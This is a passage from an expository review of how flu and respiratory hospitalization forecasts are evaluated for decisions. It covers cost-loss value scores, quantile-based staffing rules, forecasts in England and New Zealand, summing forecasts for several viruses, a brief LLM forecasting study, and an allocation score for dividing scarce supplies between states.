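| CU-BMA, with Richardson's baseline | 0.75 | 1 |
| CU-BMA, if 2014–15 also counts as severe | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never preparing, as in the study | 0.33 | 0 |
| Never preparing, with Richardson's baseline | 0 | 0 |

CU-BMA correctly forecast that outpatient visits would stay below the threshold, so the third row is a little unfair to it. But the planner has to deal with the winter that comes. And if reclassifying one season can cut a model's value from 0.83 to nothing, seven seasons are too few to estimate that value. Someone who picked one of the seven winters at random and prepared only for that one would have had a one in seven chance of a perfect score at both ratios.

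Gerlee and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and suggest using weekly events in future. Scoring each state separately would also enlarge the sample, though states often have bad winters together. Hughes and colleagues argue that local assessments of severity might also guide health care better than national ones.

### Averaging over planners who may not exist

Nobody has established a cost-loss ratio for preparing for severe flu, so Gerlee and colleagues averaged each model's value over the whole range of ratios. CU-BMA's 0.47 is one of these averages, so it gives equal weight to a planner who should prepare at a 5% chance of a severe season and one who should wait until the chance reaches 95%.

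Averaging evenly over planners can turn a measure of value back into a measure of accuracy. Imagine many planners who would each lose 1 in a severe season, with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecast gives a severe season a probability of p. Planners with ratios below p prepare, and the cost averages p²/2 across the whole group. If the season is severe, the remaining planners, a share of 1 − p, each lose 1. With perfect knowledge everyone would have prepared, at an average cost of 1/2. The forecast's extra expense is therefore

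p²/2 + (1 − p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)²/2

In a mild season, the extra expense is the p²/2 that planners spent on needless preparations. In both mild and severe seasons, the extra expense is half the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a severe season as 1 and a mild one as 0. The average of that squared difference is the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy that doesn't include costs. Richardson notes that the total saving for such a group, as a share of the possible saving, equals the usual Brier skill score.

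Gerlee and colleagues' average differs slightly because they calculate the value score at each ratio first and then average the scores. At very low ratios, even perfect knowledge saves little money, and dividing by that small saving makes a single miss lower the score a lot. The average therefore depends heavily on the lowest ratio included. Never preparing averages about 0.01 if the ratios run from 0.05 to 0.95, which is better than every model in the study except CU-BMA and ReichLab-KDE. If the ratios run from 0.01 to 0.99, it averages about −0.22.

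Wilks warned in 2001 that a single averaged score can depend very strongly on the assumed mix of cost-loss ratios. The few ratios that researchers have estimated for weather decisions are all low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one planner in eight would have a ratio of 0.125 or lower. ECMWF (2020) has since tried a "User Brier Score", which weights the Brier score by the ratios of actual users in decisions such as whether to leave a campsite ahead of strong winds. It found that these users did not want to wait for a high probability before acting.

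If hospitals have similarly low ratios, most of the flu models in the study would have been worse for them than no forecast at the start of the season. A hospital with a very low ratio would have done better to prepare every winter than to follow the ensemble. The ensemble can still have a good record on accuracy, because that record covers many weeks and places, while the value score here depends on one winter. But this result is a reason for a planner who greatly fears a shortage to keep a minimum level of preparation whatever the forecast.

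A hospital needs the score at its own cost-loss ratio, or over a plausible range such as 0.1 to 0.3, rather than the average. It also needs to know how many severe seasons the score is based on.

### Errors in the wrong direction

Gerlee and colleagues also show mathematically why accuracy scores can miss differences that matter to a planner. They compare two equally uncertain forecasts of a flu peak, one centered too low and the other too high by the same amount. If the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), the two forecasts have the same expected log score and the same expected weighted interval score (WIS).

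For the log score, this is because the size of the error enters the formula only as a square. If the outcomes have variance σ², the forecasts have variance s² and each forecast is off-center by a, both have an expected log score of

−ln√(2πs²) − (σ² + a²)/(2s²)

For the WIS, the two forecasts are mirror images of each other. Whatever penalty the low one is likely to incur because the outcome falls above its intervals, the high one is equally likely to incur because the outcome falls below. (The study's supplement multiplies the width of each interval by 2/α, a factor that belongs only on the penalties for a miss in the formula that Bracher and colleagues give. Both forecasts have intervals of the same width, so the result holds either way.)

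The planner's costs are asymmetrical. In the next table, the true distribution of the ILI peak is centered on 6.0% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the real chance of a peak above 6.6% is 27%. Both forecasts have the same spread, but each is off-center by 0.8 percentage points. An unprepared hospital again loses $10 million in a severe season.

| | Low forecast | High forecast |
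|---|---|---|
| Center of the forecast | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Expected log score | −1.74 | −1.74 |
| Forecast chance of a severe season | 8% | 58% |
| Expected expense at ratio 0.2 | $2.7 million (doesn't prepare) | $2.0 million (prepares) |
| Expected expense at ratio 0.4 | $2.7 million (doesn't prepare) | $4.0 million (prepares) |

A hospital with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 does better with the high forecast, and one with a ratio of 0.4 does better with the low one. In general, when two such forecasts lead to different decisions, the high one is cheaper if the ratio is below the true probability of a severe season. When both lead to the same decision, as they would here at a ratio of 0.05 or 0.7, the expense is the same with either forecast.

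Real flu peaks don't follow a bell curve, so the scores of a high and a low forecast won't match exactly. The result also applies only to unlogged values, because scoring on a log scale penalizes low forecasts more.

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of harm from acting on a wrong conclusion. Gerlee and colleagues argue that when people can estimate the harm from each kind of error, or at least broadly agree on it, and one error is much more harmful than the other, evaluators should judge forecasts by the harm they help to avoid. That seems right, but the first condition is hard to meet, because a hospital and its state health department could easily disagree about how much a canceled operation matters.

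### Does accuracy predict value after all?

A master's thesis that Gerlee supervised, *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast* (Blomster, 2026), suggests that accuracy and value are more closely related than the first study implied. Blomster used the same archive of national ILI forecasts but replaced the severe season with a much more common event, a rise in ILI over the next one to four weeks. The minimum rise ranged from 0% to 50%, and the cost-loss ratio from 0.05 to 0.95. The thesis's abstract mentions ten models, but its list has nine, including CU-BMA and an ensemble.

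Two of Blomster's examples show how the same probability can lead to different decisions. Both use the ensemble's forecasts from late 2013 of the probability of a rise of at least 25% one week ahead.

| Week of 2013 | ILI | Level that counts as a 25% rise | Forecast probability | ILI one week on | Planner with ratio 0.1 | Planner with a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 24% | 1.6% | Prepares needlessly | At 0.3, rightly does nothing |
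| 50 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 38% | 3.2% | Prepares in time | At 0.6, does nothing and takes the loss |

Blomster ranked the models by value for each combination of event, horizon and ratio, and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare these rankings with rankings by average error, log score and WIS. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Blomster reports the correlations only as curves on charts, and describes them as frequently "moderate to strong" and only occasionally negative, with no clear pattern across events, ratios or horizons.

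These correlations are imprecise because they compare only nine models. Two unrelated rankings of nine models would have a correlation of 0.5 or more nearly one time in ten. The consistency across many settings is more persuasive than any single value, but the settings aren't independent confirmations because they share the same models and winters.

Mostly the same models ranked highest for accuracy and for value. The ensemble and two versions of ReichLab-KCDE, a University of Massachusetts model, did best on both, while CU-BMA did poorly on both. CU-EAKFC-SIRS, however, ranked better for value than for accuracy. For a rise of at least 10% four weeks ahead, the ensemble had positive value at every cost-loss ratio. Choosing a model by its accuracy would therefore usually have been reasonable for planners watching for a rise in the next few weeks.

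Value also tended to be higher at longer horizons, even though accuracy was lower. Blomster suggests this may be because large changes in ILI are more common over four weeks than over one, which gives a forecast more chances to be useful, or because the historical baseline gets worse. The higher value at longer horizons is encouraging for hospitals, since only the ILI forecasts labeled three and four weeks ahead described future weeks.

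The two studies differ partly because Blomster's has far more data. Each season provides about 30 weekly forecasts, and rises in ILI are common, so the ranking doesn't depend on any single outcome. Blomster also measured accuracy and value on the same weekly forecasts, whereas Gerlee and colleagues compared the value of peak forecasts with a log score that covered other targets too. Blomster's baseline used each event's frequency in earlier seasons only, so it avoided the unexplained 0.32.

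The type of event probably matters as well. Predicting whether ILI will rise by 10% relies on the middle of a forecast, which also determines most of its accuracy score, but predicting whether a season will be among the worst in a decade relies on the upper end, where errors can go unnoticed for years. Blomster's events also became rare when the required rise was large. For rises of 45% or more one week ahead, they were too rare for any forecast to save money, so the value score was undefined.

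CU-BMA therefore has the best value in one study and some of the worst in the other. It may be better at recognizing severe seasons than at forecasting the next few weeks, since these are different tasks. But the only evidence for this is one correct warning, in the winter of 2017–18.

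## How many beds and staff to have ready: forecasts for hospitals

Hospital managers sometimes have to decide whether to prepare for a severe season, but more often they must decide how many beds the respiratory ward should have open in two weeks and how many nurses should be on the roster. A forecast can help them decide if they also know how much worse it is to be one nurse short than to have one to spare.

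### The advance-purchase rule

Suppose that each nurse shift costs C to book in advance, and that each shift the ward needs but hasn't booked causes a loss of L. The loss might be the price of an agency nurse at short notice, a canceled operation or harm to a patient who waits too long. Having booked x shifts, the manager pays C for one more whatever happens, and avoids L only if the ward's need, Y, turns out to be greater than x. Another shift is therefore worth booking as long as

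P(Y > x) × L > C

This is the cost-loss rule for yes-or-no choices, applied to one shift at a time. The chance of needing another shift falls as x grows, and the manager should stop when it reaches C/L. The chance that the booked shifts will be enough is then 1 − C/L, so

best number of shifts = the forecast's quantile at probability 1 − C/L

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the morning's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If a missing shift costs four times as much as a booked one, the manager should book up to the 75% quantile, and if it costs ten times as much, up to the 90% quantile.

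L is the full loss from a missing shift, before subtracting the money the hospital saved by not paying for it. A manager might instead compare net losses and say that being one nurse short is four times as bad as having one to spare. That ratio corresponds to the 80% quantile.

The loss also depends on what the hospital can do at the last minute. If an agency can always send a nurse on the day for 2.5 times the normal cost, L is 2.5 × C and the hospital should book only up to the 60% quantile. But in a bad flu week every hospital in the area will call the same agency, so a manager who estimates L from an ordinary week will probably book too few nurses.

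### From admissions to beds to nurses

FluSight forecasts admissions, which a hospital has to convert into beds and staff. If admissions are steady, a ward that admits 40 flu patients a week and keeps each for five days needs 40/7 × 5 = 28.6, or about 29 beds. With one nurse for every five patients, the ward needs six nurses at a time, or 84 nurse shifts a week if each shift is 12 hours.

The next table applies the rule to an invented forecast for this ward, with a median of 40 admissions.

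| A missing shift costs | Quantile to use | Weekly admissions | Beds | Nurses at a time | Nurse shifts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much as a booked one | 50% | 40 | 29 | 6 | 84 |
| Four times as much | 75% | 49 | 35 | 7 | 98 |
| Ten times as much | 90% | 60 | 43 | 9 | 126 |

With the same forecast, the right number of nurses is 50% higher in the last row than in the first. At $500 a shift, the difference is $21,000 a week. A manager who follows the last row will have enough nurses about nine weeks in ten, and usually more than enough. Because shortages are so expensive at that hospital, this is the right number to book, and idle shifts alone don't show that the manager overbooked.

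The conversion assumes that patients arrive evenly, which they don't. If they arrive at random at an average of 40 a week, the ward will need more than 35 beds on about one day in ten, even if the forecast of the average was perfect. The ward needs some spare beds for this, on top of those it keeps because the forecast is uncertain. The number of occupied beds also rises and falls a few days after admissions do, because patients from earlier in the week are still there.

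### One quantile or all of them

A manager who books up to the 90% quantile needs that quantile to be right and has no direct use for the others. To score a single quantile, compare what the hospital spent with what it would have spent if it had known its need. If it booked q shifts and needed y, the extra expense is C for each spare shift, or L − C for each missing one. Dividing by L, and writing τ for 1 − C/L, gives the quantile score:

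quantile score = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the hospital booked too many

quantile score = τ × (y − q) if it booked too few

At the 90% quantile, each spare shift adds 0.1 to the score and each missing shift adds 0.9. Lower is better.

The WIS is twice the average of these scores over all the quantiles in a forecast. For FluSight's 23 quantiles, this amounts to averaging over 23 planners with cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.99. Gerding and colleagues point out that statisticians proposed the usual equal weights because the result approximates an established score for whole distributions, not because they matched any public-health decision. A hospital would use the 11 quantiles below the median only if a missing nurse cost less than twice as much as a booked one.

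Two forecasts can therefore have the same WIS but lead to very different staffing costs. Suppose two services forecast how many extra nurse shifts a hospital will need in each of ten similar weeks, and each service repeats its own three quantiles every week. The hospital turns out to need 20, 28, 33, 37, 39, 41, 43, 47, 52 and 60 shifts. Each shift it books costs $500, and each shift it needs but hasn't booked costs $5,000, so it books the number of shifts at the forecast's 90% quantile.

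| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 24 | 36 |
| Median | 40 | 40 |
| 90% quantile | 44 | 56 |
| Average WIS | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Weeks inside the 80% interval | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average quantile score at 90% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Shifts booked in ten weeks | 440 | 560 |
| Shifts missing in ten weeks | 27 | 4 |
| Total cost | $355,000 | $300,000 |

The services have the same median, WIS and coverage, but following Service A costs the hospital $55,000 more. Service A forecast the low quantile well and the high one poorly, and Service B did the reverse. The WIS weights both errors equally, though the hospital never uses the low quantile. Simply counting the weeks when need exceeded each service's 90% quantile would have revealed the problem, because there were three in ten for Service A and only one for Service B.

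### What a state's forecast leaves out

A hospital can't get its own 90% quantile by multiplying the state's quantile by its usual share of admissions. If it averages 40 admissions a week, chance alone typically moves the count by about six either way, or 16%, compared with less than 2% for a state with 4,000. The hospital therefore needs a proportionally wider range, and its share of the state's patients may also change from week to week.

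Length of stay can matter as much as the number of admissions. If the ward admits 40 patients a week and they stay seven days instead of five, they fill an average of 40 beds instead of 29. With five-day stays, admissions would have to rise to 56 a week to fill 40 beds.

How sick the patients are affects staffing even if the number of beds stays the same. If five of the 29 patients need intensive care, with one nurse for every two patients, those five need three nurses. The other 24 need five, so the hospital needs eight nurses at a time instead of six. Nurses also catch flu. If 10% of them are off sick, the hospital has to roster 94 shifts to fill 84, and absences will probably be highest in the weeks with the most patients.

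### England's forecasts of admissions and beds

The UK Health Security Agency makes forecasts for hospital managers. Mellor, Tang and colleagues describe its 14-day forecasts of admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV in *Forecasting COVID-19, Influenza and RSV hospitalisations over winter 2023/24 in England*. Users also asked for the number of occupied beds, so for flu and COVID-19 the team estimated lengths of stay from past data and used them to convert forecast admissions into forecasts of occupied beds.

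| National forecast | Average error | Medians within 20% of the outcome | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu admissions | 30.9% | 39.1% | 80.7% |
| Flu beds | 10.0% | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| COVID-19 admissions | 27.3% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| COVID-19 beds | 10.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% |
| RSV admissions | 15.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |

Bed forecasts had much smaller errors because bed occupancy changes slowly and depends partly on patients already in the hospital. This is encouraging for managers, who care about beds more than admissions. But the errors are averages over all 14 days, and the first few days are the easiest to forecast and the least useful for rosters. The team also began forecasting beds later in the season, so the two flu rows cover different weeks. Carrying today's bed count forward would probably work fairly well too, and without that comparison we can't tell from the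 10% error how much the model added.

The COVID-19 bed forecasts had an average error of only about 11%, but their 90% intervals, like Influpaint's, were much too narrow and missed almost half the outcomes.

Forecasts for smaller areas were less accurate. The average error for flu beds was 18.9% in England's regions and 10.0% nationally. For flu admissions, it was 48.4% regionally and 30.9% nationally. Errors are likely to be larger for individual hospitals, which are smaller still.

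Mellor and colleagues report that regional managers discussed the forecasts at weekly meetings, where they planned capacity and arranged for hospitals to help each other. The researchers conclude that the forecasts helped reduce winter pressure. That is plausible, since managers asked for the forecasts and kept using them, but the researchers measured accuracy, not whether fewer operations were canceled or patients waited less time for a bed.

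In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) note that a hospital capacity manager may want the number of local admissions, while a national policymaker may care more about whether the epidemic is growing. They therefore scored the number and the direction separately. They counted a change of at least 20% in two weeks as an increase or a decrease, and anything smaller as stable. The direction that the flu forecast rated most likely was correct 63% of the time for England, 59% for regions and 51% for local health areas, compared with about a third of the time for guessing.

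The team then tested every combination of three models and found that the best combination for predicting numbers was not always the best for predicting direction. It compared the combinations by giving the national forecast half the weight and the regional and local forecasts a quarter each, because the most senior officials use the national forecast. A hospital manager would reverse those weights and might choose different models.

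The team also agreed with users to pause the forecasts over Christmas and New Year, because staff were away and surveillance reports came out on a different schedule. Flu peaked during the break, so managers had to rely on older forecasts when hospitals were under the most pressure, as Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy scores for the published forecasts would not include that gap.

### When the numbers are small

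New Zealand's first winter program for forecasting respiratory viruses shows that a forecast can offer little when there are few patients to count. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 weekly reports to health officials between June and October 2025. The later reports forecast 28 days ahead, long enough for many changes to staff rosters. The flu data came from four hospitals in the Auckland area, which has about 1.2 million people.

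The 95% intervals contained 99.6% of the daily flu counts, so they were somewhat too wide. The flu forecast made near the June peak had an especially wide range. For RSV, nearly every interval included zero. Much of this width is unavoidable, since a hospital might admit no RSV patients one day and several the next. A forecast of occupied beds would be steadier and probably more useful, because occupancy reflects several days of admissions.

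Plank and colleagues found that the forecasts did worst when the trend was changing quickly. They expected this because their model mostly extends the current trend. Regular reporting ended in early October. As in England, the forecasts were missing when hospitals could have used them, since a new variant of H3N2 flu kept flu activity unusually high through November and December.

### Counting every virus in the ward

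A flu forecast covers only some of the patients who need the same beds. *Comparison of the Clinical Course of Viral Respiratory Infections in Hospitalized Patients* counted 604 patients in Polish infectious-disease wards between September 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 52% had flu, 42% had COVID-19 and 6% had RSV. COVID-19 was the most common until November, so a ward that planned only for flu would have badly underestimated its fall admissions. Flu was the most common from December to February, and RSV had its largest share in March and April.

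Forecasters can predict each virus separately and add the results, or predict the total directly. In *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts*, Saha, Woo and Rennert (2026) compared the two approaches for weekly admissions in South Carolina. They first tested their models on past data from mid-November 2025 to late February 2026, then issued live forecasts for the weeks from the end of February to mid-June.

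| Average error in admissions | Adding three forecasts | Forecasting the total |
|---|---|---|
| Winter test, one week ahead | 100 | 81 |
| Winter test, two weeks ahead | 200 | 200 |
| Winter test, four weeks ahead | 218 | 156 |
| Live in spring, one week ahead | 40 | 36 |
| Live in spring, two weeks ahead | 42 | 38 |
| Live in spring, four weeks ahead | 43 | 22 |

Forecasting the total directly did better than adding up separate forecasts at four weeks, when a hospital can still change its rosters. Saha and colleagues suggest that adding the forecasts also adds up their errors, though they didn't show that this was the cause. The evidence comes from one state and about four months in each test, and the live test began after the winter peak. In the winter test, a standard seasonal model of the total had a smaller error at four weeks than their own model (141 admissions, compared with 156).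 Forecasting the total may therefore matter more than using a sophisticated model.

These were single-number forecasts, so a hospital couldn't use them to find the quantile it needs. It can't just add up the quantiles for the three viruses either. Suppose that a hospital's forecasts follow bell curves:

| | Expected admissions | Standard deviation | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 40 | 10 | 52.8 |
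| COVID-19 | 15 | 6 | 22.7 |
| RSV | 10 | 5 | 16.4 |
| Sum of the three rows | 65 | | 91.9 |
| Total, if the errors are independent | 65 | 12.7 | 81.3 |

Adding the quantiles would lead the hospital to prepare for about 11 admissions too many, or about eight beds. The sum is too high because admissions for all three viruses are unlikely to be far above forecast at the same time. The sum would be right if they always were. A hospital therefore needs to know how closely the forecast errors for the three viruses are related, which separate forecasts don't show.

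### Language models for hospital decisions

Large language models can combine admission counts with other information about a place, and may therefore suit this work. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tested the idea on COVID-19, not flu, in 60 Pennsylvania counties. They gave a language model eight weeks of figures and asked it to predict the next one. In a hybrid version, the language model first predicted three related signals, such as ventilator use, and a conventional statistical model used those predictions to forecast hospitalizations.

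| Average error one week ahead | Counties with few patients | Counties with many patients |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's value | 23.8% | 17.9% |
| Exponential smoothing, a simple trend method | 26.5% | 15.5% |
| Language model alone | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Hybrid | 31.2% | 18.8% |

The simple methods did as well or better, partly because the target was the average number of patients over 14 days. Half of those days were already in the previous week's figure, so the average couldn't change very fast. The experiment also used language models in a limited way, and its results don't apply to systems that use them to write whole forecasting programs.

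No method consistently predicted changes in advance, and most reflected them about a week late. In the busiest counties, exponential smoothing was the most accurate method, but it forecast 5.4% too few patients on average. The language model had a larger error there, but its forecasts were only 1.7% too low on average. A hospital worried about shortages might reasonably prefer the language model, or add a margin to the exponential smoothing forecast.

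The studies from England, New Zealand, South Carolina and Pennsylvania all evaluated forecasts but did not measure what happened to staffing or beds. *Application of a forecasting model to mitigate the consequences of unexpected RSV* (Casalegno, Bents and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what hospitals do with forecasts. It describes the use of a forecasting model during a surge in Lyon in 2021–22, though of RSV, not flu. To test the value of forecasts directly, researchers could give them to some regions before others and compare canceled operations, waits for a bed and spending on agency staff.

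### Scoring errors by what a hospital can absorb

Without data on outcomes or costs, an evaluator can still ask whether a forecast was close enough to be useful. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose a contextual interval score for this purpose. The user first chooses a threshold, δ, which is the size of error that would make a forecast useless. For a single-number forecast, the score is

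min(error / δ, 1)

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a useless one. For a prediction interval, the method multiplies the standard interval score by α/(2δ), where α is the probability the forecast assigns to values outside the interval, and again caps the result at 1. The overall score is the average over the median and all the intervals.

Suppose a ward can open or close ten beds at short notice, so δ is 10, and the forecast is 30 beds. If the ward needs 36 beds, the score is 0.6. If it needs 45 or 60, the score is 1.

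Marshall and colleagues tried the score only on COVID-19 forecasts. For 42 Maryland hospitals with between 30 and 919 beds, they set δ to each hospital's typical daily change in capacity multiplied by the number of days ahead. Forecasts two weeks ahead were less certain than forecasts two days ahead, but they generally scored better because the hospital had more time to correct a mistake. They also scored a national ensemble's four-week forecasts for each state and found them substantially less useful when admissions were rising or falling quickly. Unlike the WIS, these scores make sense to an administrator who doesn't know how many patients each hospital has.

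Gerding and colleagues object that the score is only informally motivated by usefulness and isn't derived from a decision. A score derived from a decision would start with the loss from each number of beds the ward might open, as the quantile score does. In the example, a ward that needs 45 beds can open ten more and is five short, while one that needs 60 is 20 short. The score treats these shortages the same, because it stops rising at the point where patients start to go without beds. Like the WIS, it also treats errors in either direction as equally bad.

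Marshall and colleagues defend the cap by arguing that a hospital can respond only so much. If it can open only 10 extra beds, it wastes no more on a forecast that is 20 beds too high than on one that is 10 too high. This argument justifies the cap only for forecasts that are too high, not for those that leave a hospital short of beds.

The score is also improper, as Marshall and colleagues say. Suppose a ward has a 40% chance of needing 20 beds, a 30% chance of needing 35 and a 30% chance of needing 50, and δ is still 10. The median is 35, and reporting it gives an expected score of 0.7. Reporting 20 would give a better expected score of 0.6, but the ward would have a 60% chance of needing at least 15 more beds than forecast. They therefore recommend the score only for looking back at past forecasts, not for competitions. A hospital that can't estimate the cost of a shortage could use it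 to see how often past forecasts were off by no more than the hospital could correct. If the hospital can estimate C and L, even roughly, the quantile score is more informative.

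## Dividing scarce supplies between states: the allocation score

When an official divides a fixed stock of antivirals between states, every course sent to one state is a course that another can't have. To divide the stock well, the official mainly needs to know how the states' needs will compare. Gerding and colleagues designed the allocation score for this kind of decision. They tested it on forecasts of COVID-19 admissions, but nobody appears to have tested it on flu forecasts.

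### Giving every state the same chance of having enough

The method starts with a loss. Gerding and colleagues use unmet need, the number of units that a state's patients need but the state doesn't have, and add it up over all the states:

loss = sum over all states of max(0, need − supply sent)

Each missing unit counts the same wherever the patient lives, and unused units cost nothing.

The next step is to find the division of supplies that would minimize the expected loss if the forecast were right. Suppose an official has 900 courses of an antiviral to divide between two states, and each admitted patient needs one course. State A's forecast is the invented December one, with a median of 420 admissions. State B's forecast is lower and more certain.

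| Chance that need stays at or below the figure | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 350 | 420 | 510 | 620 |
| State B | 335 | 360 | 390 | 420 |
| Both figures added | 685 | 780 | 900 | 1,040 |

If the official divides the courses in proportion to the medians, State A gets 485 and State B gets 415. State A then has about a 32% chance of running short and State B about a 12% chance, so a course moved from B to A is more likely to be needed. The same is true of each further course until the two chances are equal, which happens when A has 510 courses and B has 390, their 75% quantiles.

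With any number of states, the best division gives each state its quantile at the same probability. A computer can find that probability by raising or lowering it until the quantiles add up to the supply. This is an old rule in inventory management. It resembles the quantile rule for a single hospital, but the choice of quantile depends on the size of the supply rather than the loss from a shortage.

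A state's share also depends on how uncertain its forecast is. State A, which has the more uncertain forecast, would get 620 of 1,040 courses (60%) but only 350 of 685 (51%). When supplies are plentiful, the spare courses go to the state that might have an unexpectedly large outbreak, whereas in a shortage a larger share goes to the state that is almost certain to use them. If late hospital reports make a state's forecast more uncertain, the state could therefore receive less in a severe shortage, and its governor would probably object to that reason.

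### Counting the need that a perfect forecast would have met

After the outbreak, the analyst subtracts the unmet need that nobody could have avoided:

allocation score = unmet need − max(0, total need − total supply)

The best possible score is 0, which means that perfect knowledge of each state's need would not have met any more of it.

Gerding and colleagues illustrate this with two places. The forecast for each is an exponential distribution, in which small needs are the most likely but much larger ones are possible. The average need, also called the scale, is 1 in the first place and 4 in the second. For this distribution,

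quantile at probability τ = scale × −ln(1 − τ)

Because both places use the same τ, the best division is always proportional to their scales, with the second place getting four units for every one the first gets. The actual needs are 1 and 10.

| | Supply of 5 | Supply of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sent | 1 and 4 | 2 and 8 |
| Forecast chance that each place has enough | 63% | 86% |
| Unmet need | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
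| Unavoidable unmet need | 11 − 5 = 6 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| Allocation score | 0 | 1 |

Both columns use the same forecast, which predicted that the second place would need four times as much as the first, when it actually needed ten times as much. With a supply of 5, this error did no harm because patients used every unit in both places. With a supply of 10, the first place had one unit left over while the second was two short. When total need exceeds supply, the allocation score equals the number of units sent to places that didn't need them.

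The error matters most when supply is close to total need. In this example, the score rises to 1.2 at a supply of 11, which equals the total need, and falls to 0 at 12.5, when even a poor division gives both places enough. An evaluator who chooses a very small or very large supply will therefore find little difference between good and bad forecasts.

### Why the score can't guide purchases

If both forecasts in the example double, to scales of 2 and 8, the official still sends four units to the second place for every one to the first, and the score stays the same. But someone deciding how much to buy, who wants each place to have a 90% chance of having enough, would buy 11.5 units in total under the original forecast and 23 under the doubled one.

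A good allocation score therefore shows that a forecast got the states' relative needs roughly right, but not that it predicted the right total. By contrast, the weighted interval score (WIS), summed over the states, penalizes a forecast even if it was wrong by the same proportion in every state.

The doubling result is exact only when the forecasts have the same shape and differ in scale, as the two exponential distributions do. States A and B don't meet this condition. Suppose a rival model's forecasts are about 31% higher for both states at every quantile. Its 25% quantiles, 460 and 440, add up to the 900 courses available, so the recommended division would be 460 for A and 440 for B, instead of 510 and 390. Under these higher forecasts, 900 courses would probably be too few, so more of them go to State B, where the need is more certain. An error in the overall level can therefore change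 both the division and the score.

### The test on the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues used forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many teams much as FluSight does. They looked at 15 weekly rounds of forecasts, from November 22, 2021 to February 28, 2022, that predicted new hospital admissions on a single day two weeks later. The imaginary official had 15,000 units to divide among the 50 states and Washington, DC, and each admission needed one unit. That supply was more than enough before and after the wave, but too little at its peak.

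The forecasts were compared with two simple ways of dividing the supply. One used a baseline model that carried each state's latest admissions forward, and the other divided the units by population alone. The table gives averages over 13 weeks for the nine models that submitted forecasts every week. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Basis for the division | Average allocation score | Average WIS |
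|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub's ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Population | 464 | – |
| Forecast Hub's trained ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Baseline: latest value carried forward | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

Of the individual models and three ensembles, only the Hub's main ensemble did better than dividing supplies by population. An official who relied on a single model, even a fairly accurate one, would on average have met less need than one who used population alone.

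The ensemble's advantage over allocation by population was 75 units a day, which is 16% of the avoidable unmet need but only 0.5% of the supply. Gerding and colleagues point out that a score in real units lets officials judge whether such a difference matters, given how precisely they can carry out a planned division. Late trucks or rounded-up state requests could easily erase an advantage of 75 units in 15,000.

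The most accurate model by WIS, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, ranked fourth among the forecasts on the allocation score. Its WIS was slightly better than the ensemble's, but following it would have left 35% more avoidable need unmet than following the ensemble. Even so, the same four models had the best averages on both scores, the same five had the worst, and the rank correlation between the scores was 0.83. This is closer to the moderate-to-strong correlations that Blomster found for flu than to the result of Gerlee and colleagues, who found no clear relationship. Using WIS to discard the worse half of the models would have done no harm, but WIS was less useful for choosing among the rest.

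These averages come from a single wave and depend heavily on a few weeks within it. In the first three weeks of December and the last three of February, the average score across the models was below 100 because there were enough supplies for almost everyone. Scores were highest when national admissions crossed 15,000, rising in late December and falling in late January.

### An accurate forecast that divided badly

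Model rankings under the two scores could differ much more in single weeks. For January 3, 2022, near the national peak, the rank correlation between the scores across ten models was only about 0.33.

| Forecasts for January 3, 2022 | JHUAPL-Bucky | CU-select |
|---|---|---|
| Average WIS | 102 (2nd of 10) | 133 (4th of 10) |
| Allocation score | 1,358 (8th of 10) | 669 (1st of 10) |
| Tendency | Close to the outcome in many states | Too low in most states |
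| Notable oversupply | Pennsylvania, Michigan | Ohio |

Hospitals admitted 19,581 COVID-19 patients that day, so roughly 4,600 would have gone without a unit however well the official divided the supply. Following JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts would also have left about 1,360 units idle in states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, while Florida and California ran short. CU-select's forecasts were too low nearly everywhere, so the errors largely canceled out when the official compared states.

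An invented example shows the same effect. Two states need 3,000 and 1,000 units, and the official has 3,600. One model forecasts 1,500 and 500, and another forecasts 3,000 and 1,500. The first model forecasts only half of each state's need, but it gets the ratio right. If the official divides the supply in proportion to that model's forecasts, the states get 2,700 and 900 units and can use them all. The second model is much more accurate, but following it would give the states 2,400 and 1,200, leaving 200 units unused in the second state.

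In many states, JHUAPL-Bucky was still the better guide to how many patients to expect. An official who used CU-select to decide how many units to buy, as well as where to send them, would probably have bought too few. A health department could reasonably use one model for purchasing and another for distribution.

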